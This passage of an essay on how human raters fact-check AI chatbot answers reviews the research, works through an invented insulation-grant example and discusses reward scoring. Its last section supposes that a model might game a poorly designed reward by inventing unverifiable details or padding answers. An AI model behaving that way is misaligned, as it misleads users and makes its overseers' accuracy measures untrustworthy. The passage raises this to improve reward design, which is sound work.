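Some respondents worked much like lateral readers, searching elsewhere and preferring reputable sources. One looked for "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying". Seeking reputable sources is sound, but someone who looks only for confirmation may stop at the first page that agrees and miss a better one that does not. Others checked whether several websites were consistent, which helps only if the sites got their information independently.

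People also differ from professional checkers in when they decide to check. Eleven percent of respondents said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This is the newspaper editors' "sniff test", and Kelley and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle errors. Others checked only important answers, which is sensible for someone planning a party but not for a rater, who doesn't know how people will use the answers. Those who did not check often said that it took too long or that they trusted the AI, in one case "because it has access to the entire internet".

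Many people may also rely on a source's name without opening the page. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. Yet only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). ChatGPT and Copilot often misreported the broadcasters they cited, so a familiar name should prompt readers to open the link.

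Behaviour in an experiment is better evidence than survey answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

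Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer in front of them. Some checked whatever the answer was, and others never checked. The participants earned only ten pence per question, so they had little reason to spend long on each one, but raters' pay creates a similar problem. A company could reduce the effect of personal habit by requiring raters to check answers on every task.

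The chatbot's tone mattered too. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a warm chatbot or a neutral one, and those with the warm one agreed with it more often when it was wrong. A warm tone may influence raters in the same way. As a precaution, they could copy each claim into a plain list before judging it, so that they no longer see the friendly wording around it.

In this experiment, people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. The result may overstate the benefit of asking a second model, because the researchers decided in advance when the chatbot would be wrong and what wrong answer it would give. Another chatbot, answering normally, was probably less likely to repeat that mistake than to repeat one that models make on their own. Participants also chose their own sources, so those who consulted a second AI may have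 differed from the others in ways that affected their accuracy.

Asking a second model resembles lateral reading because the person looks beyond the original answer to check it. But lateral readers look for independent sources, and two models may have learned from the same texts or found the same pages. Suppose two models each get 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so an answer they agree on will be right about 94 percent of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, it will be right only 80 percent of the time, which is no better than asking one model.

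Full Fact's list shows that AI models can make the same mistake. Grok and ChatGPT both identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv, so anyone who used one to check the other could have become more confident in a falsehood. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a different wrong answer, that the video was old. Disagreement like this is more useful to a rater than agreement because it shows that at least one answer is wrong and more research is needed.

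Some people ask other humans instead. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 accounts by Reddit users who had used AI for legal advice. A minority had compared several models, and some had asked a Reddit community to examine the advice before they acted on it. Most accounts mentioned no checking, though some users may have checked and left it out of their story. Owens and colleagues argue that users relied on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. A forum can supply knowledge that the user lacks, and its members have no reason to repeat a model's mistake unless they consult the same model. But the user then has to judge the strangers' expertise, just as they had to judge the model's.

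A second model can also help by finding evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests of how well models judge claims. Models using only their built-in knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1. Additional reasoning raised this by only 0.06, and the researchers concluded that high-quality evidence mattered more than a smarter model. Newer models would probably score higher. Even so, a rater can ask a second model for the best page against a claim and read that page, without having to trust either model's verdict.

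## A checking procedure for raters, with a worked example

A rater needs a quick routine that leaves evidence another person can inspect. Google already requires its search raters to read laterally, and researchers have written careful instructions for testing whether a source supports a statement. Few published instructions combine the two, and some forbid raters from running the search that would show whether the statement is true.

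### What rater instructions already contain

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) is a 182-page manual for the people who judge the company's search results. According to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), about 16,000 people do this work for outside contractors. They score how well a page achieves its purpose and how well a result serves the person searching.

To give the page score, raters must research the website's reputation on every task. The manual supplies queries that leave out the site's own pages, such as "ibm -site:ibm.com". Google tells raters to be sceptical of what websites claim about themselves and to look for news reports, Wikipedia articles and expert opinion. In one example, an online shop for children's climbing frames looks respectable, but a search turns up a news article about fraud and reviews from customers who paid and received nothing.

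Two of the manual's other rules would suit raters of AI answers. The first is that reputation depends on the topic, so a site that people trust for funny videos may be useless for information about money. The second is that if the rater can find no reputation for a small website, the absence counts neither for nor against it, though the rater should then examine the page more closely. The second rule protects the obscure but honest sites that were missing from the Stanford tasks. The manual's main limitation for this purpose is that the rater gives one score to a page that may contain dozens of claims.

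In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe a two-step framework, "Attributable to Identified Sources", for testing a single statement against its source. The rater first sees the model's statement and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decides whether the statement is understandable. The rater then sees the source and decides whether it would be accurate to say "according to this source", followed by the statement.

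In the paper's example, a chatbot says "he was 25 years old". The conversation shows that this means George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports the statement, even if it never mentions his age. Raters don't see the source in the first step because those who can see it tend to accept a vague statement by filling in the missing details themselves.

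The framework deliberately leaves out truth and the quality of the source. One of its results shows how much support and truth can differ. Among the summaries that raters could understand, only 54 percent of the journalists' own bullet-point summaries were fully attributable to the news articles, compared with 99 percent of those that a program had assembled by copying sentences. Many of the journalists' summaries probably included something that was true but not in the article, since the journalists are unlikely to have got nearly half of them wrong.

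Several recent sets of instructions limit annotators to checking whether the evidence supports a claim. *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, tells annotators to judge only whether the cited excerpts support a claim, not whether it is correct in general. For *ragR* (2026), two annotators had to work without web searches, outside sources, AI tools or their own expertise. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), on errors in long AI-written research reports, says that annotators need not open any external link. These limits make sense for measuring support because they keep the task quick and consistent. But they leave out taking bearings, looking for a better source and finding out whether the claim is true. A rater who followed them would accept the outdated voting deadline in the earlier Westmark example.

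Other studies go further. For *DEER* (2025), two evaluators judged claims independently before discussing their disagreements, and the protocol includes a separate check of whether the source's website is trustworthy. *DeepFact* (2026) has experts compare claims in research reports with the wider literature, and allows "inconclusive" as a verdict. Jain and colleagues came closest to a fact-checker's job by having people research each sentence online, but they asked participants to avoid the option "can't confidently assess" and scored it as an error. This is defensible in an experiment where every sentence has a known label, but as a rule for paid work it would teach raters to guess.

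### The procedure applied to an invented answer

Someone asks a chatbot how to get help paying for insulation in Norrey County, an invented place. The answer contains 18 checkable claims, one of which is false. It links to the county council, a local newspaper and an organisation called the Norrey Home Comfort Alliance. The rater has time to check six claims, in the order shown in the last column.

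| No. | Claim | Link | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Warm Homes Grant helps pay for insulation | Council | – |
| 2 | The county council runs it | Council | – |
| 3 | It began in 2019 | None | – |
| 4 | Homeowners can apply | Council | – |
| 5 | Tenants can apply if the landlord agrees in writing | Council | 5 |
| 6 | Household income must be below $48,000 a year | Council | 3 |
| 7 | The grant covers up to 80 percent of the cost | Council | – |
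| 8 | It pays no more than $6,000 | Council | 4 |
| 9 | Applications close on October 31 | Newspaper | 2 |
| 10 | Applicants need an energy survey first | Council | – |
| 11 | A survey costs about $150 | Alliance | – |
| 12 | The council usually decides within four weeks | Alliance | 6 |
| 13 | Work can start before the council decides | Alliance | 1 |
| 14 | The form is on the council's website | Council | – |
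| 15 | The council approved 1,200 grants last year | Newspaper | – |
| 16 | Attic insulation lasts about 40 years | Alliance | – |
| 17 | Most homes need one day's work | Alliance | – |
| 18 | The installer must be on the council's list | Council | – |

**The rater lists every checkable claim before judging any**, as a magazine checker does. Each claim must make sense on its own. The answer's sentence "There's no need to wait before getting the installers in" becomes claim 13. The rater must also decide how finely to split them. "Up to 80 percent of the cost, to a maximum of $6,000" is two claims because either figure could be wrong, but splitting much further creates work without exposing more errors.

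**The rater ranks the claims by risk**, which combines how much harm a false claim would do and how easily it could be wrong. Raters for *VetScore* scored potential harm as a separate task. Google gives extra scrutiny to pages about health or safety, financial security, and government and society, which is a reasonable starting list. Rules, deadlines, amounts and quotations are easy to get wrong. Whether a claim sounds wrong should not affect its rank, because the rater would then be repeating the newspaper editor's sniff test. Claim 13 comes first because a household that started too early might lose $6,000, and the claim's only link is to an organisation the rater has never heard of.

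**Take bearings on each cited site.** The council is the authority on its own grant. The newspaper is well known, and its article is recent. The rater searches for the Alliance by name, excluding its own website, and finds a business report saying an insulation installer founded it. The installer benefits when work starts quickly. The Alliance could still be right about the price of a survey, but its claims about the grant need confirmation from another source.

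**Test support.** The rater finds a sentence on the Alliance's page saying that work can begin as soon as the customer books. This supports claim 13, so under the *VetScore* instructions the rater would mark the claim "yes" and move on.

**The rater searches independently in neutral words.** The rater types "Norrey Warm Homes Grant terms start of work", which doesn't assume either answer. Under the council's terms, the grant does not cover work begun before approval. The rater can skip this search for a claim that already cites the council's current rules and spend the time on claims with weaker sources.

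The rater copies the sentence from the council's terms and records the page's address, the date and the query that led there. The rater also records searches that found nothing.

**The rater chooses true, false or could not determine.** Claim 13 is false. Claims 5, 6, 8 and 9 match the council's own pages, so the rater marks them true. For claim 12, the rater runs two differently worded searches and finds only the Alliance's estimate, and the council publishes no figure, so the verdict is "could not determine", although the claim is true.

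**A second rater rechecks some claims.** The second rater should recheck every high-risk claim marked false or undetermined, along with a few random claims marked true, without seeing the first verdict. If the company waits for raters to disagree, it will miss errors on claims that only one person checked. If the two raters disagree, they compare passages, and an editor decides if they still cannot agree. In this example, the second rater would recheck claims 12 and 13.

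The costs in the next table are illustrative guesses. The last column shows whether anyone has tested the step on people rating AI output.

| Step | Cost | How failure shows | Tested on raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark claims | 2 minutes an answer | A second rater lists claims the first one missed | Partly |
| Rank by risk | 2 minutes an answer | Low-ranked claims contain as many errors as high-ranked ones | No |
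| Take bearings | 1 minute a site | The rater opened only the site's own pages | No, though Google requires it |
| Test support | 30 seconds a claim | The copied passage does not contain the claim | Yes |
| Search independently | 1 to 2 minutes a claim | Queries repeat the answer's wording | Yes, but not the neutral wording |
| Record the search | 30 seconds a claim | Another person cannot find the passage | No, though some studies did it |
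| Choose a verdict | Little time, but undetermined claims stay unsettled | A rater almost never, or very often, chooses "could not determine" | Partly |
| Use a second person | Doubles the cost of the claims sent on | The second person nearly always agrees, even on planted errors | Yes |

Nobody appears to have tested this proposed procedure as a whole. The step with the best evidence is testing support. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters, and any two of them agreed on support 88 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the task. For independent search, Jain and colleagues measured how accurately people judged sentences they had researched online, but had no group that judged the same sentences without searching. The majority votes in their study are the main evidence for using more than one person.

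*FECT* (2025), a study of AI-generated statements about call-centre conversations, gives only modest support for the first step, marking claims. Agreement between two annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.28 without guidance and 0.58 with a step-by-step guide that broke each statement into parts. The support is limited because there were only two annotators and the guide did more than split claims.

### What ranking saves

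The worked example assumes, for illustration, that the answer has one false claim, each check takes 3 minutes, checking the false claim catches the error 90 percent of the time, ranking puts that claim among the first six 70 percent of the time, and a rater costs $30 an hour. If the rater checks six claims at random, they will include the false one a third of the time, so the chance of catching the error is 0.33 × 0.9, or 30 percent. If the rater checks the six highest-ranked claims instead, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent.

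| Plan | Time | Cost | Chance of catching the error | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 18 claims | 54 minutes | $27 | 90% | $30 |
| Check six at random | 18 minutes | $9 | 30% | $30 |
| Check the six ranked highest | 18 minutes | $9 | 63% | About $14 |

Checking fewer claims at random doesn't lower the cost per error caught, so the saving comes entirely from ranking. If marking and ranking add 4 minutes, the third plan costs $11, or about $17.50 per error, which is still much cheaper. Ranking does better than chance as long as it puts the false claim in the first six more than a third of the time. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching the error would be 45 percent and the cost per error would be $20, not counting the extra minutes.

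Three minutes is plausible, since participants in the first experiment by Jain and colleagues averaged about 2.4 minutes a sentence. The 90 percent figure is probably optimistic, because those participants judged only three-quarters of the sentences correctly. At 75 percent, the three plans would catch the error 75, 25 and about 53 percent of the time, so their order would not change. The hourly rate is close to what science fact-checkers earned in 2018 and well above the pay reported for raters. Many answers contain no errors. If only one in five contained an error, every cost per error would be five times as high, or about $71 for the ranked plan.

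Ranked checking cannot measure how accurate a model is. In the example, one of the six checked claims is false, which suggests an error rate of 17 percent, but the true rate is one in 18, or under 6 percent. A company that wants an error rate needs a separate random sample of claims.

### Quality control

A company can test its raters by mixing claims with known answers into their ordinary work. The planted errors should look like real ones, such as an outdated rule with a link to a respectable newspaper. As in an entry test, the set should also include true claims from obscure websites and a few claims that nobody could settle.

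A test with few planted errors is a less reliable way to separate good raters from weak ones. Suppose a rater must catch at least 17 of 20 planted errors to pass. A rater who catches 90 percent of errors in the long run will pass about 87 percent of the time, and one who catches 70 percent will pass about 11 percent of the time. If the test has only five planted errors and the rater must catch them all, the better rater will pass about 59 percent of the time and the weaker one about 17 percent.

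The evidence for paying raters by their accuracy on planted claims is mixed. Payment helped with unfamiliar sources in the British experiment on science posts. Jain and colleagues offered participants a bonus equal to the hourly rate if at least 80 percent of their ratings were right. On the difficult sentences in this test, accuracy was 68.9 percent with the bonus and 67.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the bonus group did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, which were probably the hardest.

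Agreement between raters is easier to measure because it needs no known answers, but it must be corrected for chance. Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims, and each marks 90 true and 10 false. They both mark 83 claims true and 3 false, so they agree on 86 percent. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would agree on average on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Their raw agreement is high mainly because both marked most claims true. They agreed on only three of the 17 claims that at least one of them marked false.

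A lower rate of raw agreement can be a better result once chance agreement is taken into account. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts agreed on only 69 percent of 129 facts, but their kappa was 0.52, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 36 percent. Their agreement rose in a second round, after they discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Rashkin and colleagues trained their raters similarly. The raters had to justify every judgment in writing during a pilot of 50 to 100 items, and the researchers used the justifications to find common mistakes and rewrite the instructions.

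A reviewer can see why a rater went wrong by reading a sample of the search records, which show whether the rater copied the answer's wording into the search box, opened only the cited page or stopped at the first result that agreed. Annotators for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) returned their reasons, sources and self-reported time with each label, so keeping such records is feasible, at least for a small group of volunteers.

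Software can do part of the review. When Jain and colleagues had people write example fact-checks to train an AI, a program rejected any submission if an explanation cited no evidence or a quotation did not match the search results word for word. A program like this would catch invented or careless records with almost no effort. It would not detect that a genuine quotation came from the insulation installer, so a person still has to read some of the records.

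### Turning verdicts into a training signal

The simplest way to use claim verdicts is to turn them into the comparisons that developers already collect. Of two answers to the same question, the one without a serious false claim wins, and style decides only between equally accurate answers. This fits the usual training process, but it doesn't record which claim was wrong. A reward model given only the text of an answer also can't check when work on a Norrey home may start. It will probably learn what false claims tend to look like, so it may need the raters' evidence as well as their preferences.

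Raters' work can also train an automatic checker. Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that people had written. They also used the same people's preferences between pairs of fact-checks to train a reward model that picked the best outputs.

A more direct method gives the chatbot points for each claim. Suppose a claim earns 1 point if raters mark it true, loses 2 if they mark it false, and earns nothing if the chatbot leaves it out. If raters can always settle a claim correctly, including it raises the chatbot's score on average only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be true. That is a sensible incentive, but it depends on what happens when raters cannot settle the claim.

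The table compares two kinds of claim under this invented scheme. A sound but obscure fact is 90 percent likely to be true, and raters can settle it half the time. A made-up detail is 30 percent likely to be true, and raters can settle it only a fifth of the time.

| "Could not determine" counts as | Average points for the obscure fact | Average points for the made-up detail |
|---|---|---|
| True (+1) | +0.85 | +0.58 |
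| False (−2) | −0.65 | −1.82 |
| Neither (0) | +0.35 | −0.22 |

If raters count undetermined claims as true, they reward made-up claims that nobody can check, and the model would learn to invent precise details about obscure subjects. If raters count them as false, the model would learn to leave out accurate information that is hard to confirm, such as local news or facts recorded only in a language the raters don't read. It would become safer but less useful, especially to people whose questions are poorly covered online.

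Counting them as neither gives both claims scores with the right sign here. But the model would then lose no points for claims that raters could never settle, so it might still fill its answers with them. A small deduction, such as 0.2 points, would discourage this and still leave the obscure fact with a positive score. Better still, the scheme could reward the model for admitting the gap. "The council does not say how long decisions take" is a checkable claim, and it is more helpful than an estimate from a company with a stake in the matter.

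Experiments haven't settled any of this, and the right numbers would depend on the model and the subject. A developer who used Jain and colleagues' scoring rule as a reward would be choosing the second row of the table, because the rule counts unsupported claims as inaccurate.

Raters should label unchecked claims separately. Twelve of the 18 claims about the grant received no verdict, and recording them as true would reward any errors they contain. The scoring should also avoid rewarding padding. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, adding 18 trivial truths to an answer with one false claim in 18 halves its error rate, but the reader still loses the grant. Deducting points for each serious error, regardless of the answer's length, prevents this.

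### Objections and replies

Checking six claims per answer at $9 an answer would cost $90,000 for 10,000 answers, and checking all 18 claims in each would cost $270,000. A company can reduce this by checking only a sample of answers and favouring subjects where errors do harm. Specialised subjects are a harder problem. *DeepFact* found that checking every claim in AI-written research reports was infeasible, and that some claims outside an expert's field could take hours. Even an expert in one branch of language-model research was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on another branch. Such claims should go to a matching specialist or remain undetermined, and the company should budget for both.

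Raters don't have time to check every claim this way. At this speed, a rater with 15 minutes per task could check at most five claims, and fewer after allowing time to read the answer. Raters could instead check only the three riskiest claims and mark the rest "not checked", which would be more honest than giving a verdict on the whole answer.

There is some evidence that people rate less accurately when they work faster. When Jain and colleagues tested people from the same pool in a later round, accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The paper attributes the improvement to practice, but the average pace had also fallen from about 25 ratings an hour to 13, a figure that includes participants who had AI help. Practice and extra time may both have contributed, so a company that cut the time could lose some of the gain.

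Raters, like AI models, can all make the same mistake, and figures from Jain and colleagues suggest that they often do. If five raters were each right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. The actual majority votes, with between five and six ratings per sentence on average, were right 80.6 percent of the time.

Rashkin and colleagues also found that raters agreed with one another more than with experts. When judging whether a source supported a chatbot's statement, their raters scored 0.76 with one another and 0.54 with experts on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. When judging whether a summary was understandable, they scored 0.46 with one another and about zero with experts. The raters had all trained together as one team, which may have made their ratings more alike.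 Planted errors help because they allow raters to be compared with known answers instead of with each other. Choosing a second person with different knowledge, such as someone who lives where the rule applies, also helps.

**It favours established outlets.** Reputation research favours organisations that other people have written about, so a rater may trust a national newspaper that got a village matter wrong over a village newspaper that got it right. To limit this, the procedure has raters use reputation only to decide how much more checking a claim needs, and judge the claim itself on the evidence. Google's rule that a missing reputation is not a bad sign should also apply, and the council's own terms take precedence over any newspaper report on when work may start.

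The objection is still partly right. Google asks raters to look for agreement with well-established expert consensus on subjects such as health, and a rater who follows that rule will sometimes reject a minority view that later proves correct. Communities with few written records will also have more undetermined claims. A company should count undetermined verdicts by subject and language so it can at least see where its raters lack good sources.

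The most serious challenge to this whole approach is that software could do the search. The AI checker built by Jain and colleagues easily beat individual raters, even with a model that is now old. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, AI judges with checking tools also matched the reference verdicts on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But the set-up mattered a great deal. Even without tools, GPT-4o's agreement with those verdicts went from 63 to 78 percent when the configuration, including the prompt, was changed.

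Automatic checking still misses a lot, even when the evidence is supplied. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their company's system on 29,320 claims, each paired with a source text. It matched the best published system with 79.5 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it caught. Two commercial models that the system uses each caught only about 67 percent of unsupported claims when run alone. Some of the shortfall may come from the human labels, because all the leading systems scored about 60 percent on one of the 11 collections of claims. The system's web search was switched off, so the test measured whether the source texts supported the claims, not whether the claims were true.

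The better plan is to divide the work between AI and people. When both of those commercial models were highly confident that a claim had support, they were right 98.7 percent of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims. Jain and colleagues used their AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62 percent, and had people judge the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Across all the sentences, the combination was right 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. They chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the combination might do less well on new ones. With current models, the share that needs a person is probably smaller.

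What the software shows raters also affects their accuracy. In the same study, participants who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations got 73.3 percent of these difficult sentences right, compared with 67.3 percent for those without help. Participants who also saw its reasoning and verdicts repeated its mistakes. By the later round, the quotations no longer helped the more practised raters, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Software should therefore find pages for raters but hide its verdict until they have recorded their own.

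Agreement between tools can also reassure people more than it should. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check statistical claims with two AI tools, a table and a chart builder. Trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed. But the tools used the same dataset, so comparing them could not have revealed an error in the data. A company that hands most of the search to software should have some people check a random sample from scratch, without seeing the software's results. Otherwise, it will have no independent measure of how often the software is wrong.
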